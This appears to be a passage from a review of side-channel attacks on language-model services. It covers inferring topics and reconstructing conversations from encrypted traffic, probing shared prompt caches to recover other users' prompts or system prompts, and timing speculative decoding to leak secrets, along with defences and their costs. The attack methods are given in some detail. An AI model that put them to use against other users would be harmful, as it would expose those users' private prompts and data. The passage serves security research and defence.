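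A company with no listed fix may still have had some protection. Zhang and colleagues found in *NetEcho* that Google's and Anthropic's public chatbots had defences in 2025, but Whisper Leak tested models through the companies' APIs, which had weaker ones. DeepSeek's chatbot had no effective defence in the *NetEcho* tests, and its API only grouped one to three tokens per packet. These findings date from 2025, and the companies' defences may have changed since.

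Microsoft advises users worried about the attack to avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, use a VPN, choose a provider that has added defences, or turn off streaming.

### Topics and whole conversations in NetEcho

*NetEcho* helps explain why the same defence can work well on one service and badly on another. Zhang and colleagues compared seven common ways to build and deploy a chatbot or API. They found full protection in only one, the large AI companies' own chatbots, and attacked the other six.

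Encrypted AI traffic can reveal how many tokens the model produces in each step and how many characters each token or group of tokens contains. An observer can work out the number of tokens from the timing or size of packets. In one example from DeepSeek's API, each token came with about 264 bytes of formatting. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens, and since 804 − 3 × 264 = 12, those tokens had 12 characters in total.

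To see how much each kind of information revealed, the researchers trained classifiers to sort conversations into ten topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The medical conversations were about which disease on a list best matched a patient's symptoms, and the legal ones were about types of contract clause.

| Application | Token counts only (medical / legal) | With character counts (medical / legal) |
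|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73.3% / 54.5% | 98.2% / 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% / 53.8% | 93.7% / 88.7% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | 11.0% / 10.1% | 73.0% / 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 11.2% / 10.5% | 92.0% / 89.2% |
| A self-hosted chatbot with speculative decoding | 77.7% / 64.9% | 91.6% / 89.6% |

When the researchers simulated padding, accuracy fell to about the level in the middle column. Padding would protect the topic almost completely on GPT-4o, where the number of tokens per step revealed nothing useful. On DeepSeek's services, the attacker would still identify the topic correctly more than half the time, because DeepSeek's model can predict more than one token in a step and the number depends on the text. Speculative decoding also makes the number of tokens per step depend on the text.

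Adding fake packets gave erratic results. With one fake packet for every five real ones, accuracy barely changed in four of six tests but fell to 30% in one of the others. With one fake packet for every real one, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%.

The second half of *NetEcho* describes an attack that reconstructs entire conversations with the help of similar examples. The attacker collects these examples in a database beforehand by using the application as an ordinary customer. During the attack, a language model on the attacker's computer writes the likely reply, while the attacker's program blocks any token that doesn't fit the observed lengths. For example, if the next two tokens must have five and six characters, "Hello world" is possible because the space counts as part of the second token.

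To recover the user's prompt, the attacker gives a second language model the reconstructed reply and the prompts from the retrieved examples, ranked by how closely their traffic matches the victim's. The model writes three guesses. The attacker submits them to the real application, keeps the one whose traffic looks most like the victim's, and adds the results to the database. The attacker repeats this process up to three times.

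Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on 1,200 conversations for about $55 in fees and 150 hours of computing on their own graphics cards. For legal replies, they scored character-by-character similarity to the original from 0 to 1. The retrieved examples scored 0.42 before any reconstruction. The reconstructions scored 0.90 on DeepSeek's chatbot, which exposed the length of every token, but only 0.49 on GPT-4o's API, which grouped tokens together. On average, the GPT-4o reconstructions were slightly further in meaning from the originals than the retrieved examples were.

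The researchers reported a success rate of 95%, but they counted a success whenever the average of the similarity scores for the prompt and the reply was above 0.5, so a well-reconstructed reply could make up for a poor guess at the prompt. Reconstructed legal prompts had an average similarity in meaning of only 0.54–0.58.

The attack scaled to a more varied application. With 100 legal topics, some far more common than others, the topic classifier was right 92% of the time on a chatbot built on GPT-4o and 80% on the API. This required a database of 80,000 conversations, which cost about $1,000 to collect.

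### AI agents and their users' occupations

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search. Each step leaves its own pattern in the traffic. An agent that makes an image may send a short description, pause while the image generator works, and then send a large burst of data. A conversation without tools produces a much steadier flow.

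In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built an attack, AgentPrint, to exploit these patterns. They first needed requests that would bring out each agent's typical behaviour, since an email-writing agent may answer a casual health question like any other chatbot. They asked the agents for examples of suitable requests, refined these using the agents' documentation, and recorded the resulting traffic. They then divided the traffic into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network on the counts.

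The network was 94.1% accurate at recognising which of five types of activity an agent was performing, and 86.7% accurate at recognising which of 50 agents the user was talking to. When the researchers added agents that were not in the training data, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 0.80.

The agents a person uses can hint at their occupation. Someone who often consults a diagnostic agent and a medical literature search is more likely to be a doctor than a software engineer. The researchers sorted the 923 occupations in a US government-sponsored database into 12 broad groups and estimated how relevant each agent was to each group. They then guessed a person's group from the agents they used over time, and counted a guess as correct if the right group was among the top three. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time if all groups were equally common.

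The top three predictions included the correct occupational group for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, compared with 58.9% across all occupations. In a test of 49 real people with experience of AI agents, the figure was 69.1%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points because the sample was small. This test used the participants' preferred agents, so it mainly supports the step of inferring occupation from agents. An eavesdropper would first have to identify the agents correctly, and errors in that step reduced accuracy almost proportionally.

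### A benchmark of 60,000 interactions

These studies are hard to compare because they used different models, topics and measures of success. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues released a shared traffic dataset with their paper *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts to each of 10 open models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions in total. They ran the models on their own server, so the traffic lacks the defences of commercial chatbots and much of the noise of the internet.

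The prompts came from six categories, including summarising, writing code, mathematics and requests meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and tested it on prompts it hadn't seen. Using only the replies, the classifiers identified the category 67.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7% without explaining the difference. Code and mathematics were the easiest to confuse, as both tend to produce long answers in several steps. Each category had only ten prompts, so it's uncertain how well the result would apply to other questions.

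The size of the user's message alone identified the category 51.7% of the time. The typical encrypted request was 1,388 bytes in one category and under 80 bytes in another. This difference comes more from the chosen prompts than from the categories, so the researchers preferred to rely on the replies.

Identifying which model had produced a reply was much easier. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time in the main test (97.7% according to the abstract). Most of the information came from bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. The sizes of bursts in the replies supplied an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten equally likely models.

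The benchmark also includes groups of two to five AI agents that work on a task together. The number of runs is given as 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the body of the paper. The tasks fall into ten categories, such as fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that an observer could see the traffic between the agents and their language model but not the messages between agents. A classifier identified the category 85.3% of the time when the agents could all communicate with each other and 86.0% when one central agent coordinated them, though the figure in the abstract is up to 90.7%. With traffic from only one agent, the classifier was right 66.5% and 78.0% of the time, respectively.

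The classifier relied partly on how the agents were organised. Its accuracy dropped from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on one arrangement and tested it on the other. An attacker would therefore get the best results by collecting training examples from a system organised like the target's.

The study tested two changes that don't require a new network protocol, but only against attempts to identify the model. It didn't test padding or token batching. Adding instructions before and after the prompt cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. But the classifier had learned from replies produced without these changes, and an attacker who knew about them could retrain it on new examples. McDonald and Bar Or varied the temperature of GPT-4o and found no statistically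 significant effect on how well their attack detected the topic.

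## Prompt caches shared between customers

Some AI services store the computation they did on one customer's prompt and reuse it for other customers. Reuse makes a reply start sooner, so a customer who times their own requests may be able to tell whether someone else recently sent a particular text. Unlike an eavesdropper, this customer may not need access to the victim's network traffic.

### How prefix caching works

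Many prompts begin with the same text as an earlier prompt. A developer may put the same page of instructions before every question, and a chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again with each new message. With prefix caching, the server reuses the keys and values it stored for that text and skips that part of prefill.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, splits each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives every block a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the calculation as

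h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

where H is the hash function. Because each code depends on the one before it, a block matches only if everything before it matches too. The server looks up the blocks in order, stops at the first one it doesn't have, loads the stored keys and values up to that point and computes the rest.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, give a simple example. After someone has sent "The quick brown fox jumps", a prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't reuse anything. (In practice, the matching text also has to fill at least one block.)

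Addagada measured how much a match, or hit, shortens the time to first token, using a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed everything and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache.

Some applications also use a *semantic cache*, which stores complete answers and matches questions by meaning. It turns each question into a vector and returns a stored answer if that vector is close enough to an earlier question's. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "recommend a comedy movie" could get the answer stored for "give me suggestions for a comedy movie". A hit skips the model, so the time difference between a hit and a miss is much larger.

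### Testing guesses against the cache

To check whether a text is cached, an attacker sends it and requests a one-token reply, so that the total response time is the time to first token. A reply that arrives much faster than usual for a new prompt of that length suggests that someone sent the same text recently.

Recovering unknown text takes many such tests, but far fewer if the attacker can guess one token at a time. Suppose the attacker knows how a prompt begins and wants the next six tokens, each of which could be any of 1,000 candidates. Guessing all six together could take up to 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ tests. But if the cache reveals a match after every token, the attacker can find the first token in at most 1,000 tests, keep it and move on to the second. All six then take at most 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 tests.

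A cache that matches only whole blocks removes most of the feedback that confirms a partial guess. If all six unknown tokens fall in one 16-token block, the attacker gets no cache hit until all six are right, and must again search 10¹⁸ combinations. For a whole block of arbitrary text, Addagada puts the number at about 10⁸³. Older versions of vLLM could match single tokens, but version 0.26 can't. SGLang, another open-source server, stores prompts in a tree that allows finer matches.

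Blocks give much less protection when the prompt follows a template. Addagada's example is a banking assistant that fills in "Show transactions for account ___ in ___". Anyone who uses the assistant can learn the fixed wording, so an attacker has 10⁸ possibilities to try for an eight-digit account number, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if they know its first few digits. Checking whether a particular account appeared in a prompt takes a single request, or up to 12 if the month is unknown and falls in the same block.

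*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to measure how easily real prompts can be guessed. The researchers used software to find personal details in public collections of prompts, hid those details, and had a small language model fill the gaps. In one large collection of chats, 24% of prompts contained personal details, and the model recovered 23% of the hidden details. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the paper's examples of personal details include public information such as Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

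### Why this is harder on a real service

An attacker can't make a measurement more reliable just by repeating it. The first probe puts the attacker's own text in the cache, so the second will be fast whether or not the victim ever sent that text. Song and colleagues sent batches of unrelated requests between probes to push old data out of the cache, but these requests can also push out the victim's prompt before the attacker has finished.

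The victim's cached prompt may expire before the attacker probes for it. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report that providers say they keep cached prompts for between about five minutes and 24 hours. A large service also runs many servers, often with separate caches, so the probe may reach a server that doesn't hold the victim's prompt. Network delays and server queues add noise to every measurement. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute.

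The model, the hardware and the load all affect how easily a hit can be told from a miss. Pennas and colleagues timed hits and misses on vLLM with models of between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the smallest model the difference was negligible, because computing the prompt from scratch took so little time. Larger models had bigger gaps, which showed up with shorter matching text. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller on an H100 GPU than on the older A100, because the H100 processes a miss faster. When many requests arrived at once, waiting time made hits almost impossible to tell from misses.

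Gu and colleagues tested Fireworks AI's service and found no clear link between model size and how easy a cache hit was to detect. This may not conflict with the result from Pennas and colleagues, who ran most of their models on the same single GPU, while a commercial provider may run its larger models on more or faster GPUs.

### Attacks on laboratory servers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented PromptPeek, an early attack on shared prompt caches, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It uses the order in which replies come back. SGLang can be set to serve the requests with the longest cache match first. The attacker surrounds each guess with dummy requests, and a guess that matches a cached prompt is served before them. The order of replies gives a clear signal even when the time difference is tiny, and lets the attacker rebuild a prompt token by token. Addagada cites success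 rates of 99–100% on SGLang but describes the attack as a comparison of timing patterns, which doesn't fit the passage that Sun and Xiao quote from the PromptPeek paper. By 2026, SGLang served requests in order of arrival by default, so the published attack would work only where an operator had chosen the longest-match setting.

Song and colleagues' attack works without that setting because it times each probe directly. One target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer writes for an application and may want to keep from competitors. On their own test servers, the researchers could tell with 99% accuracy whether a single token was in the cache. They wrongly reported a hit for 0.3% of wrong candidates, so it helps to try likely tokens first and repeat promising measurements. The attack recovered 89% of tokens correctly and needed an average of 111 requests per recovered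 token. At that rate, a 200-token system prompt would take about 22,000 requests.

They also attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, to find out what other users had asked about. They could distinguish cache hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy using one trial and 95.4% using five.

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) built a medical consultation template on vLLM with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and type of question. An attacker who knows the template guesses the fields in order, moving to the next when the timing shows a match. Earlier matches help with later guesses, because age and gender make some diseases more likely and the disease suggests the symptoms. The researchers padded the longer fields to a fixed length, which made it easier to tell where one field's match ended and the next began.

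The table shows the results when the attacker had five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a cache that held 250,000 tokens. Every guess had to match exactly.

| How the attacker chose guesses | Disease | Symptoms | Whole form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values from example consultations | 45.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| A simple statistical model of how fields relate | 54.0% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Word-by-word probabilities | 62.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
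| A language model trained on the examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main results are 62%, 13.5% and 12.5%, but no single method achieved all three. The random guesses did fairly well on diseases, which suggests that much of the success came from how common some conditions are. Without the limits, the word-by-word method recovered 49% of complete forms, but averaged about 500,000 requests and nearly 22 hours. The attacker also wouldn't know whose form they had recovered.

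In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested legal questions against GPTCache. They grouped a large collection of questions by meaning and sent probes from different groups until one got a stored answer. Success rates ranged from 43% for infringement cases to 100% for traffic accidents, property disputes and compulsory demolition. A stored answer shows that someone asked a similar question, but doesn't reveal the exact wording.

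The third kind of cache under attack is used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The same passage can appear at different places in different prompts, so a prefix cache often can't reuse it. Some servers therefore store passages separately and reuse them wherever they occur. In 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues published SpliceLeak, an attack on this kind of cache. According to Sun and Xiao (a different team), SpliceLeak detects a step-like pattern in the time to first token, finds the length of the unknown text and then its content, and can need as few as 63 requests per token.

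### An audit of commercial services

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers to see whether their customers shared a cache, which laboratory attacks can't show. They used two accounts, one as the "victim" and the other as the "attacker", and sent only prompts they had made up.

Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so there was practically no chance that another customer had sent the same thing. To attempt a hit, the victim account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and the attacker account then sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending. To produce a miss, the attacker account sent a completely new prompt. The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures

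D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

where F_hit(t) is the share of attempted hits that the service answered within time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for misses. For example, if a service answered 80% of attempted hits but only 10% of misses within 300 milliseconds, the difference at that point would be 0.7. D is the largest such difference. If the service didn't share a cache between the two accounts, both sets of timings would follow the same distribution and D would usually be small.

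Gu and colleagues reported caching only if chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, D has to be at least about 0.27 to meet that standard. They made the standard slightly stricter when they ran several tests on one service. The largest tests cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each for the chat models.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested for caching first within one account, then between two users in the same organisation, and finally between two unconnected customers. It detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between all customers of at least one model.

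| Provider and model | Who shared the cache | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Microsoft Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77 |
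| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.71 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.79 |

Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well a single timing distinguishes attempted cache hits from misses, and guessing would score about 0.5. The Replicate figure uses processing times the server reported, while the others use times the customer measured.

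OpenAI's entry in the upper part of the table is an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search, not a chat model. The researchers found no sharing between organisations for GPT-4o mini, and no caching at Amazon, Cohere, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI or Together AI. DeepSeek used a cache and said so in its responses, but hits were no faster than misses in the tests, and each user had a separate cache.

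The shared cache also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model processes text in only one direction, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Reusing the cached start of a text gives exact results only if no token depends on the tokens after it. This is true of chat models, but some embedding models process text in both directions.

These tests show that sharing took place, but they made detection easy by using two prompts with 4,750 tokens in common, far more than most private messages contain. In further tests, detection was fairly steady for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more and fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. Gu and colleagues tried to recover a prompt token by token and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token. They considered Song and colleagues' method unlikely to be a real-world threat at the time, because the demonstration ran without network delays and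 relied on clearing the cache and knowing what kind of prompts to expect.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them 60 days before publication. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting how their caches work. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

### Where providers draw the line now

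According to Sun and Xiao, by October 2026 commercial services limited cache sharing to one organisation, workspace or account. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Azure by subscription, Amazon's Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project, and that Anthropic has moved from separating them by organisation to separating them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account.

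vLLM leaves the decision to whoever runs it. A 2025 security advisory, CVE-2025-46570, warned that its shared cache could leak information through timing, and its developers then added an option called `cache_salt`. A salt is an extra value that goes into the first block's hash:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens in block 0)

Two customers with different salts get different codes for the same text, so none of their blocks match. Customers with the same salt can still share cached blocks. The option is off by default, which leaves one cache for everyone.

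A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models usually sends all its users' messages through its own account, so the AI provider sees a single customer. Resellers do the same for many clients. Song and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude and DeepSeek, among others, shared caches in ways that made them vulnerable, and tested an attack on a document summariser built on a commercial model. Gu and colleagues found that neither Claude nor DeepSeek shared caches between unconnected customers, but that separation wouldn't protect two users of the same summariser from each other.

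### What the defences cost

Separating caches makes the server repeat work when two customers send the same text. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, because different customers rarely send long prompts with identical openings. Pennas and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 30% of requests shared an opening with another user's. Both could be right for different services. Overlap is likely to be greatest among users of one application, because they all send the same instructions from its developer. Separating caches by account preserves the savings for these users but still allows leaks between them.

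Several research groups have tried to keep some sharing between users while blocking attacks.

SafeKV, which Chu, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps every new cache entry private until a checker finds nothing sensitive in it. The checker first applies simple rules and passes harder cases to a language model. CachePrune, from much of the same team as PromptPeek, also shares only material it classifies as harmless. At its strictest, it shares only fixed instructions and retrieved documents.

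CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cached block of text and ignores what the text means. When a second user reuses someone else's block, the server allows it but flags the block. After that, other users can reuse the text up to the flag but can't continue into blocks that belong to someone else. Suppose two customers send the same form with different names. The server flags the end of the shared wording, and a third customer who tries names one after another gets no hits on the other customers' names. An optional component turns the protection off when hits and misses take about the same time, for example under heavy load.

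Addagada's KVGov gives each customer a secret salt, as in vLLM, but can add the salt at the point where prompts start to differ. Customers can then share the cache for the standard opening while keeping the private part separate.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared but delays some replies. It counts how many different continuations people try after a sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, it delays the entire reply for every hit after that opening, so the hit looks like a miss. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

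| Defence | Reported cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | About 45% longer median time to first token with a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load | Yan and Zhang's tests on a real server |
| SafeKV | Checks that take from 6.5 milliseconds to 4.5 seconds | A version that Pennas and colleagues rebuilt from the paper |
| CacheSolidarity | 0.007 milliseconds per request, with overall performance within 5–10% of full sharing | Its developers' tests on a real server |
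| KVGov with a shared opening | About 7% of the time that caching saves | An estimate based on one timing measurement |
| Mirage | Full speed until the limit, then the delay of a miss | Its developers' tests on a real server |

How much these defenses reduce performance depends heavily on the traffic. Pennas and colleagues built five test workloads from real chat prompts. Separate caches did about as well as the alternatives when users repeated their own prompts but shared little text with each other. When prompts overlapped only between users, separate caches produced no hits. SafeKV checks prompts in the background, but other users can't reuse a prompt until its checks finish. In most of the tests, the checker shared a GPU with the main model, and SafeKV did much better when the checker had its own.

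None of the sharing schemes protects everything. In simulated attacks, SafeKV protected 97% of prompts and CacheSolidarity 96%. SafeKV's checker missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". CacheSolidarity only flags a block after someone has reused it, so it can't stop an attacker whose first guess is right. Mirage also lets the first few guesses through. Yan and Zhang report that it cut the success rate of three known attacks almost to chance, but those attacks rebuild a prompt through many guesses, and an attacker who only wants to confirm one text may need only one guess.

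The evidence for KVGov is the weakest. Addagada measured the timing gap on a real GPU but tested the defence only in simulation. The 7% loss is based on the assumption that 2,000 of a prompt's 2,119 tokens are the same for everyone.

### The limits of hiding cache hits

Delaying the reply to a probe may not be enough to hide a cache hit, because the hit also shortens the wait for requests queued behind the probe. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao showed how to detect that shorter wait without timing the probe.

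Servers such as vLLM work in steps, and each step processes a limited number of tokens, 2,048 by default on the GPU used in the main tests. An attacker might send a probe of a 256-token guess and 48 new tokens, then a separate request of 2,000 new tokens. If the guess is in the cache, the server has 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens to process, which fit in one step. If it isn't, the total exceeds the limit by 256 tokens, and the second request has to wait for another step.

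The attacker times only the second request, which Sun and Xiao call a *listener*. In a test on an otherwise idle server, an earlier request kept the server busy and marked the start. The first listener's answer came after about 153 milliseconds when the guess was in the cache and 304–309 milliseconds when it wasn't. The difference was about as large even when only one 16-token block matched.

The researchers measure success by the *advantage*, which is the probability that the attack labels a text as cached when it is, minus the probability that it does so when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. The idle-server attack scored about 0.99. To simulate a busy service, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure and sent a burst of 20 to 176 requests around each probe. The attack scored at least 0.98 on texts of 256 tokens or more at up to half the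 server's capacity. Timing the probe itself scored at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text under the same load.

False positives still matter when few of the texts an attacker tests are in the cache. If 1 in 100 is cached, a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time, by the researchers' conservative estimate. At 1 in 1,000, the figure falls to 14%.

Random delays would have to be very long to hide the effect, because an attacker can average over many listeners. On an idle server, reducing the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. CacheSolidarity allowed the first hit, and the attack detected it with an advantage of 0.98. CacheSolidarity's flags also revealed information, since they change how much of a later request the server can reuse. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but the attack would probably work against it, because Mirage lets the GPU move on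 to other requests after a hit and the listeners measure that saving.

The researchers also tested the kind of document system that CachePrune allows to share retrieved passages. The attacker had to identify which of four passages the system had looked up for another user's question. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% of the time when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew when the user had asked the question.

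The researchers ran all these tests on their own servers, not on any commercial service. The attack detects whether a given text is in the cache but doesn't reconstruct unknown prompts. It is much weaker when a company spreads requests across several servers regardless of what each has cached. With four servers, a single probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11, although sending a probe to each server raised it to as much as 0.41.

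Sun and Xiao also prove a more general limit. If customers benefit from each other's cached text, the benefit has to show up somewhere in what they observe, and an attacker can observe it too. For a text that *k* other accounts have sent, the average time a customer gains is at most

R × k × ε

where R is the range of possible response times and ε is the largest advantage the system allows an attacker. If response times range over one second, one other account has sent the text, and ε is 0.01, the gain is at most 10 milliseconds. If 100 other accounts have sent it, the limit rises to the full second and no longer rules anything out. This fits the intuition that a template used by hundreds of people reveals little about any one of them. At zero leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider can keep the savings.

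Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for every group of people who don't trust each other, even within one account. The AI provider often can't tell these groups apart, so the company that runs the chatbot or resells the service would have to supply a different salt for each group.

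## Speculative decoding and reply length: what the speed of an answer reveals

Separating caches between customers only affects the wait for the first token. After that, the pace of a reply still depends on its content in many services, because they use speculative decoding, which produces predictable text faster than surprising text. An eavesdropper who records the timing or size of encrypted packets can see where the model sped up. The total time also indicates the reply's length, since more tokens take longer to generate.

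### Guessing ahead and checking

Language models produce tokens one at a time, but they can check several at once. Given a proposed continuation, the model scores every token of it in a single step, which takes about as long as producing one token. Speculative decoding uses this in repeated rounds:

1. A cheap method, often a much smaller model, guesses the next k tokens. These guesses are the draft.
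2. The main model checks all k guesses in one step.
3. The server keeps the guesses up to the first one that the main model rejects and discards the rest.
4. The main model adds one token of its own, which either replaces the rejected guess or, if every guess passed, continues the text.

Suppose the reply so far is "I need more details" and the draft is "about your rash today". The main model might accept the first three words and replace "today" with a full stop, so the round produces four tokens. If it had rejected "about", the round would have produced only one.

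When the main model always picks its most likely token, the server accepts a guess that matches that token. *EntMTP* (2026), a paper on faster generation, gives the rule for when the model picks tokens with some randomness. The server accepts a guess with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the main model gives that token and q is the probability the draft method gave it. For example, it accepts a guess with q = 0.6 and p = 0.3 half the time. After a rejection, the server picks a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the draft method did. The output then follows exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had worked alone, so only the speed changes.

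A simple way to estimate the gain, which *Speculation at a Distance* (2026) also uses, is to give every guess the same chance *a* of passing, whatever happened to the others. The first guess survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on. With the main model's own token, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With k = 4, this gives 3.36 tokens for a = 0.8 and 1.65 for a = 0.4. A round takes about the same time however many guesses are accepted, so the more predictable text arrives about twice as fast.

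In real text, the chance that a guess is accepted varies from word to word. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026), a study of attacks that only slow speculative decoding down, uses a more general formula that gives each guess its own chance. A stock phrase may pass in one round, while an unusual name can take several. An attacker wants the resulting sequence of tokens per round, such as 5, 5, 1, 2, 1, 4. If the server sends each round's tokens in one message, the message size reveals the number. If it sends them separately, each round's messages arrive almost together, followed by a gap.

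### Timing attacks on GPT and Claude

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) was the first to show that a network observer could exploit these differences. Carlini and Nasr, who worked at Google DeepMind, told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April, then published it in October.

They first ran five methods of speeding up a model, including speculative decoding, on their own server. The simulated victim asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. A classifier could tell the two requests apart almost every time from packet timing alone. The researchers compared only the first 150 tokens, so the classifier couldn't use the length of the reply. In a less artificial test, the victim had a conversation about either medical symptoms or a coding task. After ten messages, the classifier identified the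 subject correctly in 89.5–99.8% of cases, depending on the method.

OpenAI hadn't said which methods it used, so the researchers checked whether GPT-4's speed depended on the difficulty of the request. The June 2023 version took equally long on easy and hard requests. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on easy ones. Speculative decoding would produce this pattern, but so could other methods.

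| Service | What the attacker had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API | Which of two known prompts | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API | Which of two known prompts | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT's website, GPT-4 | Medical or programming question | 79% | 50% |
| ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o | Medical or programming question | 82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT's website, GPT-4 | Which of ten languages | 49% | 10% |
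| ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o | Which of ten languages | 48% | 10% |

The attack on Claude initially succeeded only 60% of the time because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which distorted the timing. But each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the researchers could count the tokens from the packet size and correct for the grouping.

The first two rows show that information leaks, but an eavesdropper rarely knows that someone will send one of two particular prompts. The website tests are closer to real use, but they relied on packet sizes as well as times, so part of their success may come from the length of tokens in different languages rather than the model's speed. The topic test also used only 40 questions, each asked 20 times.

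An attacker would have to keep the classifier up to date. Over a month, the attack on Claude kept working, while the attack on GPT-4 slowly got worse. The attack on GPT-3.5 worked well until its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI changed how it ran the model.

### Recovering a secret number

Carlini and Nasr also considered an active attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt and make the victim's device send it repeatedly, but can't read the prompt or the replies. A dishonest company that builds an app on another company's model might be in this position if it controls the prompt template while the user's data stays on the device.

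The attack uses questions that the main model can answer but the smaller draft model can't. The researchers put a number from 1 to 1,000 in the prompt, then asked whether its first digit was, say, 7. When the question was worded awkwardly enough, the draft model always guessed "no". If the correct answer was "yes", the main model rejected the guess and the server had to draft again, which delayed the second token. If it was "no", the main model accepted the guess and the second token could follow at once, so the attacker could infer the answer from the timing.

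When the question was worded plainly, both models understood it, so the delay indicated the right answer only 56.2% of the time. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the question over ten rounds and kept the versions that worked best. This cost about $0.20 and raised the success rate to 97.2% with a 7-billion-parameter main model. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate reached 99.3%.

An attacker can test each digit in turn, which takes at most 30 questions for a three-digit number. If each answer has a 97.2% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is only about 75%. Carlini and Nasr suggest using the questions to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand and then applying a slower method. In a separate test, they identified which of 1,000 known prompts the victim had sent. They added 100 different instructions, such as to answer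 briefly or talk like a pirate, and compared the timings with ones they had recorded beforehand.

The abstract mentions phone and credit card numbers, but the tests used much shorter numbers. The active attack ran only on open models that the researchers controlled, not on ChatGPT or Claude.

### Identifying one of 50 medical questions

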